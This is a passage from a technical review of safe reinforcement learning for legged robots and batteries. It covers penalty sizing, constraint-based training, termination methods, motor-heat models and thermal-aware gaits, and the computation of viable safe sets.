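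The proof compares the return from leaving the safe set with the return from staying inside. An agent that leaves can collect at most R_out per step for T + 1 steps, and then it receives the penalty p, which discounting multiplies by at least γ^T. Raising p therefore lowers the return from leaving without limit. It does not change the return of a policy that stays inside, because that policy never receives the penalty. At some finite p, leaving becomes worse than staying inside, even from the least favourable safe state. Raising p further does not make the optimal policy any more cautious, because that policy already avoids the penalty.

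A constraint budget of zero removes the usual bound on the Lagrange multiplier, but a finite penalty is still enough for machines that meet these assumptions.

The penalty p* may be very large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, V_min is zero and the discount factor is 0.99, the formula gives 13 for a delay of up to 10 steps, 177 for 100 steps and 2.3 million for 1,000 steps. The delivery robot makes ten decisions per second. If it drives too far from its charger, it may take another half hour, or 18,000 steps, to reach its 20% floor, and p* is then a number with 81 digits. A smaller penalty than p* may be enough, but even the smallest sufficient penalty can grow exponentially with the delay. Massiani and colleagues show this with a robot that can fall off a shelf, a simple example for which the formula is exact. With their settings, the penalty for hitting the ground must exceed 4.4 if the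 fall takes one unit of time, and 39 if it takes three.

They suggest penalising the earliest event that makes failure inevitable. For the delivery robot, that means penalising it when it passes the point from which it can no longer get back to its charger, instead of when it reaches 20% half an hour later. A discount factor closer to 1 also helps, although it can raise the required penalty again if safe states have negative rewards.

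The size of the penalty needed also depends on the reward for the task. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to avoid both crashing and drifting out of radio range, and computed the optimal policies on a grid of states. When the satellite earned a point only for resting at its target height, any penalty above zero was enough. When it earned a point for being near that height at any speed, it could collect rewards on its way to a crash, and the penalty had to be 111. A reward function that subtracted reward for speed and thrust required a penalty of 136, because it made some safe states unattractive.

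The result does not hold when the budget allows some violations. In one example, a machine is allowed to fail with a small positive probability. Only a penalty of exactly 10 makes the right policy optimal, but at that value every other policy scores the same, including one that always fails.

### Large penalties in training

The theorem applies only to a policy that maximises the penalised return exactly, so it gives no guarantee for the policies the agent tries during training. An agent without a model of the machine discovers a penalty by incurring it, so a robot that trains on its real battery has to drain the battery below the floor before it can learn from the penalty. Massiani and colleagues state that they do not address safety during learning.

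Even after training, a neural network may not come close enough to the optimum. The proof assumes that the values of safe and unsafe states are independent, but in a neural network they share parameters, so a very low value outside the safe set can also distort the values inside it. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty is enough in this case. They also assume that the machine faces no random disturbances. They expect the result to extend to disturbances if there is a set of states from which the machine can withstand all of them. Without such a set, a large penalty may only make the policy worse.

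Although no penalty is too large in theory, Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large one can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble in practice, and they recommend the smallest penalty that is sufficient. For example, if one step in a batch of 1,000 incurs a penalty of 10,000, it lowers the average reward by 10 points per step, while good driving might raise it by less than 1. The update then depends almost entirely on whether the batch contained a violation, and the easiest way for the agent to avoid violations is often to stand still.

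Finding a workable penalty takes trial and error. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) describes the process for a simulated four-legged robot learning to trot. At first, parts of its body other than its feet made contact in about 32% of steps. A penalty of 1 reduced this to 21%, a penalty of 100 to 2%, and a penalty of 10,000 to almost zero. The robot's feet also slipped. A slipping penalty of 10,000 solved this but cut the reward for forward speed from 0.96 to 0.78, so the engineers went back to 1,000. Adding a penalty for the wrong gait then made the slipping slightly worse again. The engineers needed nine training runs in all, compared with three when they expressed the same three requirements as constraints with physical thresholds.

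### Constrained training for torque and joint speed

Kim and colleagues used constraints of this kind to train seven simulated robots, six with four legs and one with two, weighing between 11 and 135 kg. They took the limits for torque and joint speed from each robot's description file. At each step they measured the share of joints outside their limits, and they allowed this share to average at most 0.025. A logarithmic barrier, similar to the one in the previous section, pushed the policy away from this threshold. Such a barrier is undefined for a policy that already exceeds the threshold, as an untrained one usually does, so the method temporarily raised the threshold to just above the policy's current average and lowered it as the policy improved.

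After training, the average cost was at most 0.004 for torque and 0.021 for joint speed on all seven robots. Kim and colleagues also recorded about 25 minutes of outdoor walking with a real robot, Raibo, and the average cost was 0.002 for torque and 0.001 for joint speed. Both averages are far below the threshold, but a hard limit would require them to be zero. Raibo has 12 joints and its policy runs 100 times a second, so at that sampling rate a cost of 0.002 means roughly 3,600 joint readings above the torque limit in 25 minutes.

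The method also needs a critic that predicts future cost for every constraint, which makes it more complicated than a penalty. Kim and colleagues kept the extra work small by predicting all the costs with one shared network, which needed 0.1 million parameters for ten constraints instead of a million for separate networks.

### Constraints as Terminations

In *CaT* (2024), Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues introduced a method that needs no cost critics. Its name, Constraints as Terminations, describes the idea. Instead of ending the episode at every violation, the method ends it with a probability that grows with the size of the violation. The agent maximises

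$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(\prod_{t'=0}^{t}\gamma\,(1-\delta_{t'})\right) r_t\right]$$

where δ is the probability of termination at each step:

$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

c_i⁺ is the amount by which the robot exceeds the i-th limit, or zero if it is within that limit. The scale c_i^max is a moving average of the largest violations in recent batches, and p_i^max is the highest termination probability for that constraint. If the robot breaks several limits at once, only the largest termination probability applies.

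If the simulated robot crosses a limit, the algorithm multiplies all rewards from that step onwards by 1 − δ when it calculates the return. No random draw takes place, and the robot carries on. Chane-Sane and colleagues added this to PPO, the policy gradient method from the previous section, with a few lines of code.

Suppose a joint has a torque limit of 3 Nm, the largest recent violations average 2 Nm, and p^max is 0.25. A torque of 3.5 Nm exceeds the limit by 0.5 Nm, so δ is 0.25 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.0625, and the agent loses about 6% of its future reward. If it does this at every step, its effective discount factor drops from 0.99 to 0.928, and the horizon over which it collects rewards shrinks from about 100 steps to 14. As the agent improves, the largest violations become smaller. Once they average 0.5 Nm, the agent loses 25% of its future reward for the same torque.

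A violation removes a share δ of the future reward, so designers don't have to tune a penalty to the reward's scale. However, the rewards must not be negative. Multiplying a negative future return by 1 − δ brings it closer to zero, so the agent would gain from a violation, just as it does when termination ends a series of negative rewards.

Chane-Sane and colleagues distinguish "hard" constraints, with p^max = 1, from "soft" ones, for which p^max rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. The hard constraints cover collisions of the knees or body and the force on each foot. The constraints on torque and joint speed are soft, which lets the robot exceed them while it is still learning to walk. Neither kind is a hard limit in the sense used here, because the method never blocks a command.

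They first trained policies for Solo-12, a light four-legged robot with 12 joints, to walk on flat ground in simulation. The table shows the average total reward and the share of time in which at least one joint's torque exceeded 3 Nm, over four training seeds.

| Method | Reward | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Termination at any violation | 0 | not applicable |
| p^max = 1 for every constraint | 0 | not applicable |
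| N-P3O | 593.2 | 8% |
| Constraints as Terminations | 682.9 | 0.5% |

Strict termination failed completely. The robot had to satisfy more than 60 constraint terms, and Chane-Sane and colleagues suspect that an untrained robot always violates at least one. Every episode then ends before the agent can earn a reward or learn which movements would reduce the violation. With graded termination, the agent can learn this because a smaller violation is penalized less.

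N-P3O is their own version of P3O, one of the constrained methods in the previous section. To get it to learn at all, they grouped similar constraints together and turned two requirements on the robot's steps into rewards, so it was not compared under quite the same conditions. In a ten-second episode, 8% is 0.8 seconds above the torque limit and 0.5% is 0.05 seconds.

### Tests on the Solo-12 robot

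Chane-Sane and colleagues then trained policies for rougher ground and transferred them to a real Solo-12 without further training. An external motion capture system supplied the robot's position, which determined the map of the ground that the policy received. The robot had to climb stairs forwards and sideways, cross a slope, and climb a platform about as high as its body. One version of the policy earned a reward for following the commanded speed. In another, following that speed was a constraint, so moving too slowly also reduced future reward. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the share of time above the torque limit, averaged over ten attempts with each of four trained policies.

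| Obstacle | Speed as a reward | Speed as a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forwards | 100% / 0.08% | 97.5% / 0.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% / 0.3% | 85% / 1.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% / 0.3% | 95% / 1.2% |
| Platform | 77.5% / 1.1% | 85% / 3.4% |

The first version often would not climb the stairs sideways. The second usually did, but it spent more time above the torque limit on every obstacle. Chane-Sane and colleagues think the second version was more likely to explore unsafe movements to keep up its speed. That fits the formula, since only the largest termination probability counts at each step. When a robot is already losing future reward for being slow, a small excess of torque does not reduce that reward further.

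Too many constraints can also make violations more frequent. When the researchers applied their rules for a natural walking style on all terrain, the average success rate dropped to 34% and the robot spent 3.7% of the time above the torque limit. One of the rules required the body to stay level, which is impossible on stairs.

### Later robots

*SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues, 2024), a second project with Solo-12, replaced the external motion capture with a depth camera on the robot. The researchers first used Constraints as Terminations to train a policy that knew the exact terrain, then trained the camera policy with an algorithm that could reuse recordings of the first one. To keep rewards from becoming negative, they added a bonus of 0.5 at every step and raised any negative total to zero. They also took the square root of each violation so that one extreme value had less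 influence on the scale. A violation one hundredth the size of the largest then produces a tenth of the maximum termination probability.

In simulation, the constrained policy exceeded the torque limit at the examined joints less than 4% of the time on most courses, counting only successful runs. A camera policy trained without constraints got further, but it broke the limits so much more often that the researchers considered it unsuitable for the real robot. On the real Solo-12, the constrained policy climbed a 40 cm step in 85% of attempts, leapt a 35 cm gap in 70%, and crawled under a 20 cm obstacle every time.

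Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*, applied the method to Bolt, an armless two-legged robot with pointed feet and the same motors as Solo-12. They limited torque, joint speed and joint acceleration in training, and varied the simulated friction, masses and delays so that the policy would work on the real robot. Bolt's top walking speed was 0.54 on a scale that adjusts for leg length, about the same as a typical human walk. It recovered when the researchers pulled a carpet from under it, and a separately trained policy made more than 50 jumps in a row.

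These results show that a policy trained with actuator limits can control a very unstable robot, but they don't show how well it stays within those limits. Roux and colleagues measured speed, energy use, ground forces and resistance to pushes, but did not report how often the torque exceeded its limit. They found that the average force on a foot was 90% of the robot's weight and took this as confirmation that the force limit held in practice, but the force could still have exceeded the limit briefly at each impact.

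Other groups have combined walking with the use of an arm. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) uses the same termination formula, and *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to a legged robot for work on the Moon. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that earlier work had not studied how the terminations interact with reward design. They are bound to interact because a violation takes away a share of the agent's future reward. The penalty is therefore large for an agent that expects a lot of reward and close to zero for one that is stuck and receiving almost none.

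### Limits missing from the simulation

A policy can only learn the limits that its training includes. After the experiments with the depth camera, Chane-Sane and colleagues reported that their policy respected the motor limits but had probably been hitting the battery's limit on electrical current. They had not anticipated this, and neither the simulation nor the constraints included that limit. They believe the overloads damaged the batteries and so made the problem worse as the tests went on.

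A limit can also be present but wrong. *MUJICA* (2026), a paper on robots with both wheels and legs, criticises earlier controllers that cap torque at a fixed maximum, because a direct-current motor can produce less torque at high speed. The equations in Traue and colleagues' simulator show why. For a motor with permanent magnets and a steady current, the highest possible torque is

$$T_{\max}(\omega) = \frac{\Psi\,(u_{\max} - \Psi\omega)}{R}$$

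where u_max is the highest voltage, R is the electrical resistance, ω is the speed and Ψ is a constant of the motor. As the motor turns faster, it generates a voltage Ψω of its own that opposes the supply, which leaves less to drive the current. In this simple model, a motor that can produce 3 Nm at standstill can produce only 1.5 Nm at half its top speed. A policy trained with a fixed limit of 3 Nm may rely on torque that the real motor cannot deliver. Constraints as Terminations can handle the varying limit if the violation is measured as |τ| − T_max(ω), where τ is the torque, instead of |τ| − 3.

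## Limits that are reached slowly: motor heat

Penalties and terminations work best when a violation follows soon after the action that caused it. A walking robot may take half an hour to overheat a motor, and at 50 commands per second it will have received 90,000 commands by then. Each command added a little heat, but none broke the limit on its own. Long delays make it hard to work out which earlier actions caused a result, a problem known as credit assignment.

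A motor heats up mainly because of the electrical resistance of its windings. The heat grows with the square of the torque, so doubling the torque quadruples the heat. The motor's firmware (its built-in software) switches it off at a cutoff temperature. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a small research robot on which a stalled knee motor shut down at 72 °C after about 30 minutes. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues, 2026), a four-legged robot with wheels for feet, running on its manufacturer's controller, overheated after 36 minutes on one day and 26 minutes on the next. In *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid being prepared for a race ran only about 50 m before its firmware stopped the motors and it fell.

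### A model of one motor

The temperature T of a single motor roughly follows

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = k\,u - g\,(T - T_a)$$

where u is the average squared torque and T_a is the air temperature. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, measured the constants for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that weighs about 16 kg. Each squared newton-metre produces k = 0.494 W of heat. A thigh or calf motor loses g = 0.18 W to still air for every degree by which it is warmer than the air, and it takes C = 421 J to warm a motor by one degree.

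If the motor starts at air temperature, it warms by

$$T(t) - T_a = \frac{k\,u}{g}\left(1 - e^{-g t / C}\right)$$

The time constant C/g is about 39 minutes. An average squared torque of 20 produces 9.9 W of heat. Matsuzawa and colleagues measured an average squared torque of 20.5 in the hip motors of their overheating robot. The table compares this load with that of a more demanding gait.

| Time | Rise at u = 20 | Rise at u = 30 |
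|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.47 °C | 0.70 °C |
| 10 minutes | 12 °C | 19 °C |
| 1 hour | 43 °C | 65 °C |
| Long run | 55 °C | 82 °C |

The Go2 shuts down when any motor reaches about 86 °C. In a 25 °C room, the motor temperature would level off at 80 °C with the first gait, which could continue indefinitely, while the second gait would trigger the shutdown after about 53 minutes. After 20 seconds, the motor temperatures for the two gaits differ by less than a quarter of a degree.

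Real long-run temperature rises are lower than the one-motor model predicts, because a motor also passes heat to neighbouring motors and to the body. With these paths included, Ségas and colleagues estimate that an extra 10 W raises a motor's final temperature by about 20 °C, compared with 55 °C in the one-motor model. Air moving at 1 m/s also increases the cooling of a front thigh or calf motor by half. However, friction adds heat, as does the rise in the windings' resistance, which is about 22% higher at 80 °C than at 25 °C.

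The same balance gives the torque a motor can sustain indefinitely. *RAIPAL* (2026), a paper on a humanoid arm, divides the permitted temperature rise by the thermal resistance to get the permitted heating power, then converts that power into a torque. With a limit of 80 °C, a 20 °C room and the Go2 constants, the one-motor model gives a permitted heating power of 10.8 W, or a steady torque of 4.7 Nm. Capping torque at this level would be safe but needlessly restrictive, since a cool motor can exceed it for many minutes without overheating.

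### Why short episodes hide the problem

Kim, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study on Agility, Efficiency, and Impact Absorption of Bipedal Robots*, use typical settings for training a walking robot: 50 decisions per second, episodes of 20 seconds and a discount factor of 0.99. These settings give the agent a horizon of about two seconds, so a shutdown many minutes later has practically no effect on the return it maximises. The researchers penalise a three-second average of squared torque instead of simulating temperature. This keeps the signal within the agent's horizon, but they tuned the thresholds by hand to prevent wasteful postures and tested the method only in simulation.

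A discount factor of 0.99999 would extend the horizon to 33 minutes. But a single 40-minute episode takes as much simulation as 120 episodes of 20 seconds, and learning also slows down. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) collects proofs and experiments in which higher discount factors delay convergence. *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022) ran the same pendulum task at 20, 100 and 500 commands per second, raising the discount factor to keep the horizon the same length in seconds. Performance fell as the number of steps grew, which the paper attributes to noisier gradient estimates.

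Other machines have the same difficulty. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent could change a water flow and see the effect within about five minutes, but the order in which the chillers switched on had consequences over several weeks, so the engineers left that decision out of the live experiment. *Faster Reinforcement Learning by Freezing Slow States* (2023) proposes a more general remedy, grouping many steps into one long period and holding the slow quantities fixed while planning within it. In *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), Holme, Rabault and colleagues found that agents controlling a simulated rocket engine learned more reliably when they observed its circulating combustion waves from a frame that moved with them. This removed the fast rotation from the agents' observations and left the slower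 changes they had to control.

Agents reach some actuator limits quickly enough to learn them in ordinary training. In *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to swing along monkey bars, which can overload its shoulders and elbows within seconds. Their stand-in for winding temperature rises from 0 to 1 in about 2.6 seconds at half the motor's maximum torque. The agent can experience the whole rise in one episode, so it can learn from a penalty on values above 0.8. Battery voltage drops even faster under load. Before the researchers modelled this drop, the jump to the first bar drew so much current that the robot's power supply failed. After they added the drop to the simulation and penalised low voltage, the failure did not recur in any hardware trial.

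### Observing temperature and limiting its rate of rise

Torque takes a long time to change a motor's temperature, but it changes the rate of heating at once. Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *Olaf*, used this for a walking robot of the Disney character, whose small neck motors support a heavy head. They replaced the limit T ≤ T_max with a condition on the rate:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} \le \kappa\,(T_{\max} - T)$$

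This is a barrier condition, a tool from control theory that slows the permitted approach to a limit as the limit gets closer. With Olaf's values, T_max = 80 °C and κ = 0.312 per second, the temperature may rise by 1.56 °C per second at 75 °C, by 0.31 °C per second at 79 °C and not at all at 80 °C. During training, the agent loses reward in proportion to any excess over the permitted rate. The costumed neck heats up quickly, with a time constant of 26 seconds. Without this penalty, its hottest motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds. With it, the robot repeated the same head movements for an hour, and the motor averaged 77.3 °C in the final minute.

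In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) applied the barrier condition to all 12 motors of a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot whose motors heat up over minutes. They added a thermal model of the whole robot to the simulator and gave the policy the motor temperatures as inputs. An episode of 20 seconds is too short to heat a cool motor, so they started the motors at random temperatures of up to 70 °C, ten degrees above their chosen limit. Many episodes therefore began close to the limit, where the condition matters. They also used random payloads and pushes, which put more strain on the motors.

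With a 3 kg payload and a commanded speed of 1 m/s, the real robot overheated a front knee motor after about 7 minutes when its policy was trained without the thermal reward. With the reward, it walked for about 27 minutes, until the battery was empty, and all motors stayed below 60 °C. In simulation, the robot trained with the reward held its body higher and took more frequent steps, so its legs supported the same weight with less torque. The real runs took place outdoors and started at different temperatures, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

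The policy also walked cautiously when its motors were cool, which Qian and colleagues say limits it on stairs and steep slopes. Ségas and colleagues see a deeper problem with rewards based on the rate of heating. In the one-motor model, the gait with u = 20 heats a motor by 0.023 °C per second at room temperature but no longer heats it once it has settled at 80 °C. The same gait therefore scores badly or well depending on the motor's temperature at the start of the episode.

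### Correcting the gait as the motors warm up

Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, tried to remove the excessive caution by training two policies for the A1. They trained the first to cross stairs, slopes and rough ground, with no reward for staying cool, and then froze it. They then trained a residual policy, which observes the motor temperatures and adds a correction to each joint position that the frozen policy outputs. The reward penalizes large corrections, which discourages the residual policy from changing a good gait.

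Its thermal reward is

$$R_{\mathrm{th}} = -1000 \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{dT_i}{dt}\, \exp\bigl(-\min(0.35\,(60 - T_i),\, 0)\bigr)$$

For a motor at 65 °C, the exponential factor multiplies the penalty for further heating by 5.8. The paper describes a penalty that is almost zero at low temperatures and grows from around 50 °C, but in the printed formula the factor stays at 1 up to 60 °C.

In simulated trials with a 3 kg payload, the combined policy crossed stairs and slopes about as well as the frozen policy alone when the motors started at 30 °C. When the motors started at 58 °C, they overheated in about 70% of trials with the frozen policy and fewer than 10% with the combined one. But at that temperature the combined policy drifted off its path in about 70% of trials on stairs and 45% on slopes, because it had learned to turn away from climbs that heated the motors too quickly. Turning away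 protects the motors but would be a poor solution on a narrow staircase.

Wan and colleagues also trained a single policy with the same thermal reward. On difficult terrain the robot eventually stood still, so they had to finish the training on nearly flat ground. They then tested the policies outdoors on a 650 m route with stairs, grass and cobblestones. The robot fell while descending stairs with the single policy and overheated after about 5 minutes with the frozen policy. With the combined policy, it completed the route in about 13 minutes with every motor below 50 °C. The combined policy was therefore limiting heat while the motors were still well below their limit, which fits the printed formula better than the description. The test ended with the route, so it does not show how much longer the robot could have walked.

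### Penalising the temperature a gait leads to

Ségas and colleagues avoid the delay by calculating the motors' final temperatures. If a robot keeps walking in the same way, its motors eventually lose heat as fast as they produce it, and their temperatures stop changing. These final temperatures depend on the gait, the surrounding air and the robot's speed, but not on how hot the motors are now. A change in torque alters the prediction within one gait cycle, even though the motor takes more than half an hour to reach its new temperature.

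Their thermal model has 13 nodes, one for each motor and one for the body. Each motor node receives heat from its windings, friction and electronics, and loses heat to the air, the body and its neighbours. The strongest thermal link is between the calf and thigh motors, which sit side by side. The researchers fitted the model's 22 parameters to two recordings of more than four hours each.

Temperature measurements alone cannot determine these parameters, because doubling every heat source, heat capacity and cooling rate leaves the temperature curves unchanged. The researchers therefore first measured the robot's electrical power and used it to fix the heating constants. Without this step, the fitted idle power was 18 W, although the robot drew 44 W. The full model's average error was below 1 °C on 21 further recordings, which included a second robot and payloads of up to 10 kg.

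With the 13 temperatures in one vector, the model has the form

$$\mathbf{C}\,\frac{d\mathbf{T}}{dt} = -\mathbf{A}\,\mathbf{T} + \mathbf{b}$$

where **A** describes how heat leaves and moves between the nodes, with an adjustment for the change in resistance, and **b** contains the heat sources and the effect of the air. At the steady state nothing changes, so the left side is zero and the final temperatures solve

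$$\mathbf{A}\,\mathbf{T}_{\mathrm{ss}} = \mathbf{b}$$

The heat capacities disappear, since they affect only how long the warming takes. A computer solves these 13 equations in microseconds, so the simulator can do it at every training step:

1. Average each joint's squared torque and speed over roughly the last second.
2. Calculate **A** and **b** for a 30 °C room and the commanded walking speed. Using the actual speed would let the agent lower its predicted temperatures by walking faster than commanded, because moving air cools the motors.
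3. Solve for the final temperatures and discard the one for the body.
4. Combine the 12 motor temperatures into a single penalty.

The last step needs care because one overheated motor is enough to stop the robot. Matsuzawa and colleagues trained a policy that regularly lifted the robot's wheels off the ground, which reduced the load on its hips. Total squared torque rose by 15%, but the hottest motor levelled off at around 60 °C, whereas it reached 84 °C after 34 minutes under the manufacturer's controller. The manufacturer's controller would still have scored better under a penalty on total squared torque, even though it overheated.

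Ségas and colleagues use a soft maximum. They rescale each temperature so that 40 °C or less becomes 0 and 80 °C becomes 1, and then calculate

$$r_{\mathrm{th}} = \left(\frac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{12} x_i^{20}\right)^{1/20}$$

where x_i is the rescaled temperature of motor i. If one motor is heading for 80 °C and the other eleven for 60 °C, the result is 0.88. Lowering the hottest prediction to 70 °C reduces it to 0.66, while lowering one of the others to 50 °C makes almost no difference. An ordinary maximum would ignore every motor except the hottest, but the soft version also responds to others that are nearly as hot.

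The policy never observes a temperature. The researchers first trained it for 5,000 iterations to cross difficult terrain, then switched on the penalty with a weight of −0.2.

### Endurance tests on the Go2

On flat ground at 1 m/s with a 5 kg payload, the robot shut down after 19 minutes and 1.1 km when it used a policy trained without the thermal reward. With the new policy, it walked for 174 minutes and 10 km, until the battery was empty, and its hottest motor stayed 14 °C below the shutdown threshold. The robot crouched under the baseline policy but walked upright on straighter legs under the new one, which reduced the torque at the calves.

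The upright gait also drew less power than the baseline, 142 W against 244 W. At 244 W, the energy that lasted 174 minutes would have lasted about 100, so the baseline would have had a much shorter range even with perfect cooling.

In the second test, the robot walked a 239 m factory circuit with steep stairs and a ramp, without a payload. It overheated after 111 minutes and 25 laps with the baseline. With the new policy, it completed 47 laps in 193 minutes before the battery ran out, and its hottest motor peaked at 64 °C.

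On stairs in simulation, the policy's error in tracking its commanded speed was 18–19% larger than the baseline's, or about 0.02 to 0.03 m/s at a command of 0.8 m/s. On uphill slopes, however, the robot finished about 20% closer to its target position. A weight of −0.3 lowered the hottest predicted temperature by another 2 to 4 °C but also reduced accuracy on rough ground and downhill slopes, so the researchers kept −0.2.

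The table collects the robot tests of the three methods. It cannot rank them, because the robots, loads, routes and baselines differ.

| Test | Baseline | Thermal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues: A1, 3 kg, flat ground | overheated after 7 minutes | battery empty after 27 minutes |
| Wan and colleagues: A1, 3 kg, outdoor route | overheated after 5 minutes | finished the route in 13 minutes |
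| Ségas and colleagues: Go2, 5 kg, flat ground | overheated after 19 minutes | battery empty after 174 minutes |
| Ségas and colleagues: Go2, no payload, factory circuit | overheated after 111 minutes | battery empty after 193 minutes |

Ségas and colleagues report one run of each policy in each setting, but a ninefold difference in walking time is unlikely to be chance. Air temperature does not explain the improvement, because the baseline ran in the cooler room both times. It is less clear how much of the improvement required the thermal model. In simulation with a 5 kg payload, the baseline's hottest motor was on course to reach 131 °C and the new policy's 72 °C. A baseline with a stronger penalty on squared torque reached 80 °C, which is below the shutdown threshold and accounts for most of the improvement. The researchers did not test that simpler policy on the robot.

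### The cutoff remains in place

The reward of Ségas and colleagues creates a margin but does not enforce the limit. Final temperatures rise at least as much as the air temperature, so the 14 °C margin in a 26 °C room would be gone once the air reached about 40 °C. A policy that does not observe temperature cannot react when a motor is already hot, for example after the robot has pushed against an obstacle. It may also be too cautious, because the penalty treats a few seconds of hard climbing as if it would continue indefinitely. Ségas and colleagues plan to add a governor that adjusts the commanded speed based on the model's predictions.

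Until then, only the firmware stops a Go2 motor from overheating. It protects the motor by cutting power to it, and the robot may collapse as a result. Inami and colleagues therefore added a gentler limit to their racing humanoid, a Unitree G1. They penalised hip torque in training and attached plates that conduct heat away from the motors. During a race, a separate program monitors the temperature of the electronics that drive the motors. Above 120 °C, it lowers the speed cap towards 2 m/s over four seconds. At 127 °C, three degrees below the firmware cutoff, it commands a stop.

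In the 100 m race, the robot started with a speed cap of 5.6 m/s, and its motor temperature passed 120 °C after 22 seconds. The program slowed the robot down, the temperature peaked at 123 °C, and the robot finished. For the 1,500 m race, the team set the cap at 4 m/s from the start, and the temperature peaked at 119 °C near the finish.

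## Which states can still be kept within the limits

A robot can be within all its limits and still be certain to break one later. Suppose the delivery robot has 28% of its charge left, which is 40 Wh above its 20% floor, and reaching the nearest charger takes 50 Wh. The charge will stay above the floor for a while, but no action can keep it there, because even standing still uses energy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control* (Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues, 2026) describes such a robot as past a "point of no return" and classifies every state beyond that point as unsafe.

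A check on the current charge cannot prevent this, because the charge the robot needs depends on where it is. A fixed charge threshold for returning home, like PX4's, works only if the trip home never takes more energy than remains at that threshold.

### The largest safe set

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define the largest safe set, Ω*, as the largest set of permitted states with one property: in each of these states, the robot has an action after which every possible next state is also in the set. Control engineers call a set with this property controlled invariant. The safe actions in a state s are

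$$\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{safe}}(s) = \{a : \text{every possible next state lies in } \Omega^*\}$$

A robot that starts in Ω* and takes only safe actions never breaks a limit. Outside Ω*, no policy can rule out a violation.

Other papers use "safe" and "feasible" differently. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) calls a state safe if it satisfies the limits now, and feasible for a given policy if following that policy from there never violates them. A robot with 60 Wh to spare and a charger 50 Wh away is in Ω*, but it will still run out if its policy is to finish the deliveries first.

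To compute Ω*, start with all the states that satisfy the limits and repeatedly remove the doomed ones:

$$\Omega_0 = \{s : \text{every limit holds in } s\}$$

$$\Omega_{k+1} = \{s \in \Omega_k : \text{some action keeps every possible next state in } \Omega_k\}$$

When a round removes nothing, the remaining states are Ω*. With finitely many states, this happens after at most as many rounds as there are states.

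For example, suppose a robot moves along a corridor with a charger at one end. Every action, including waiting, uses one unit of charge, and the charge must not fall below zero. The first round removes the states in which the robot is away from the charger with no charge left. The second removes those with one unit of charge at a distance of two or more steps, and the third removes those with two units at three or more steps. The states that finally remain are those in which the robot has at least one unit for each step back to the charger. The state with five units at a distance of six steps is removed only in the sixth round, because the charge would first fall below zero on the sixth action.

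*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) uses the same definition for a hypersonic vehicle, after grouping the vehicle's continuous flight states into a finite number of cells.

### How much charge each place requires

The same procedure works for a real battery if the charge is part of the state, but the number of states grows quickly. A map with 10,000 places and one charge level per watt-hour, from 0 to 400 Wh above the floor, has about 4 million states. Measuring the charge in hundredths of a watt-hour raises this to 400 million.

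*Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes* (Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues, 2020) introduced a model that leaves the battery's charge out of the state. In a consumption Markov decision process, an action always uses the same whole number of units of charge in a given state. Reload states instantly fill the battery to capacity, and the agent keeps count of its charge between reloads.

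Each place then needs only one number, the least charge with which the robot is certain to reach a charger:

$$v(s) = \min_a \Bigl[\, C(s,a) + \max_{t}\, v(t) \Bigr]$$

C(s,a) is the charge that action a uses in state s, and t ranges over the possible next states. At a charger, v is zero. Because the formula takes a maximum, the robot must have enough charge for the worst outcome, however unlikely, so the calculation doesn't use the transition probabilities.

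Reaching a charger is no use if the robot cannot get from there to another charger, or back to the same one, on a full battery. Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints*, therefore remove useless chargers as well:

1. Treat every charger as usable.
2. Set v to infinity everywhere except at usable chargers, where it is zero, and apply the equation repeatedly until nothing changes.
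3. For each usable charger, calculate the charge needed to leave it and reach a usable charger again. If this exceeds the battery's capacity, strike the charger off the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no more chargers drop out.

Suppose a battery holds 100 units and the drive out of a valley to the next charger takes 120. The first pass removes the charger at the bottom of the valley, and the second removes any other charger whose only road leads into the valley.

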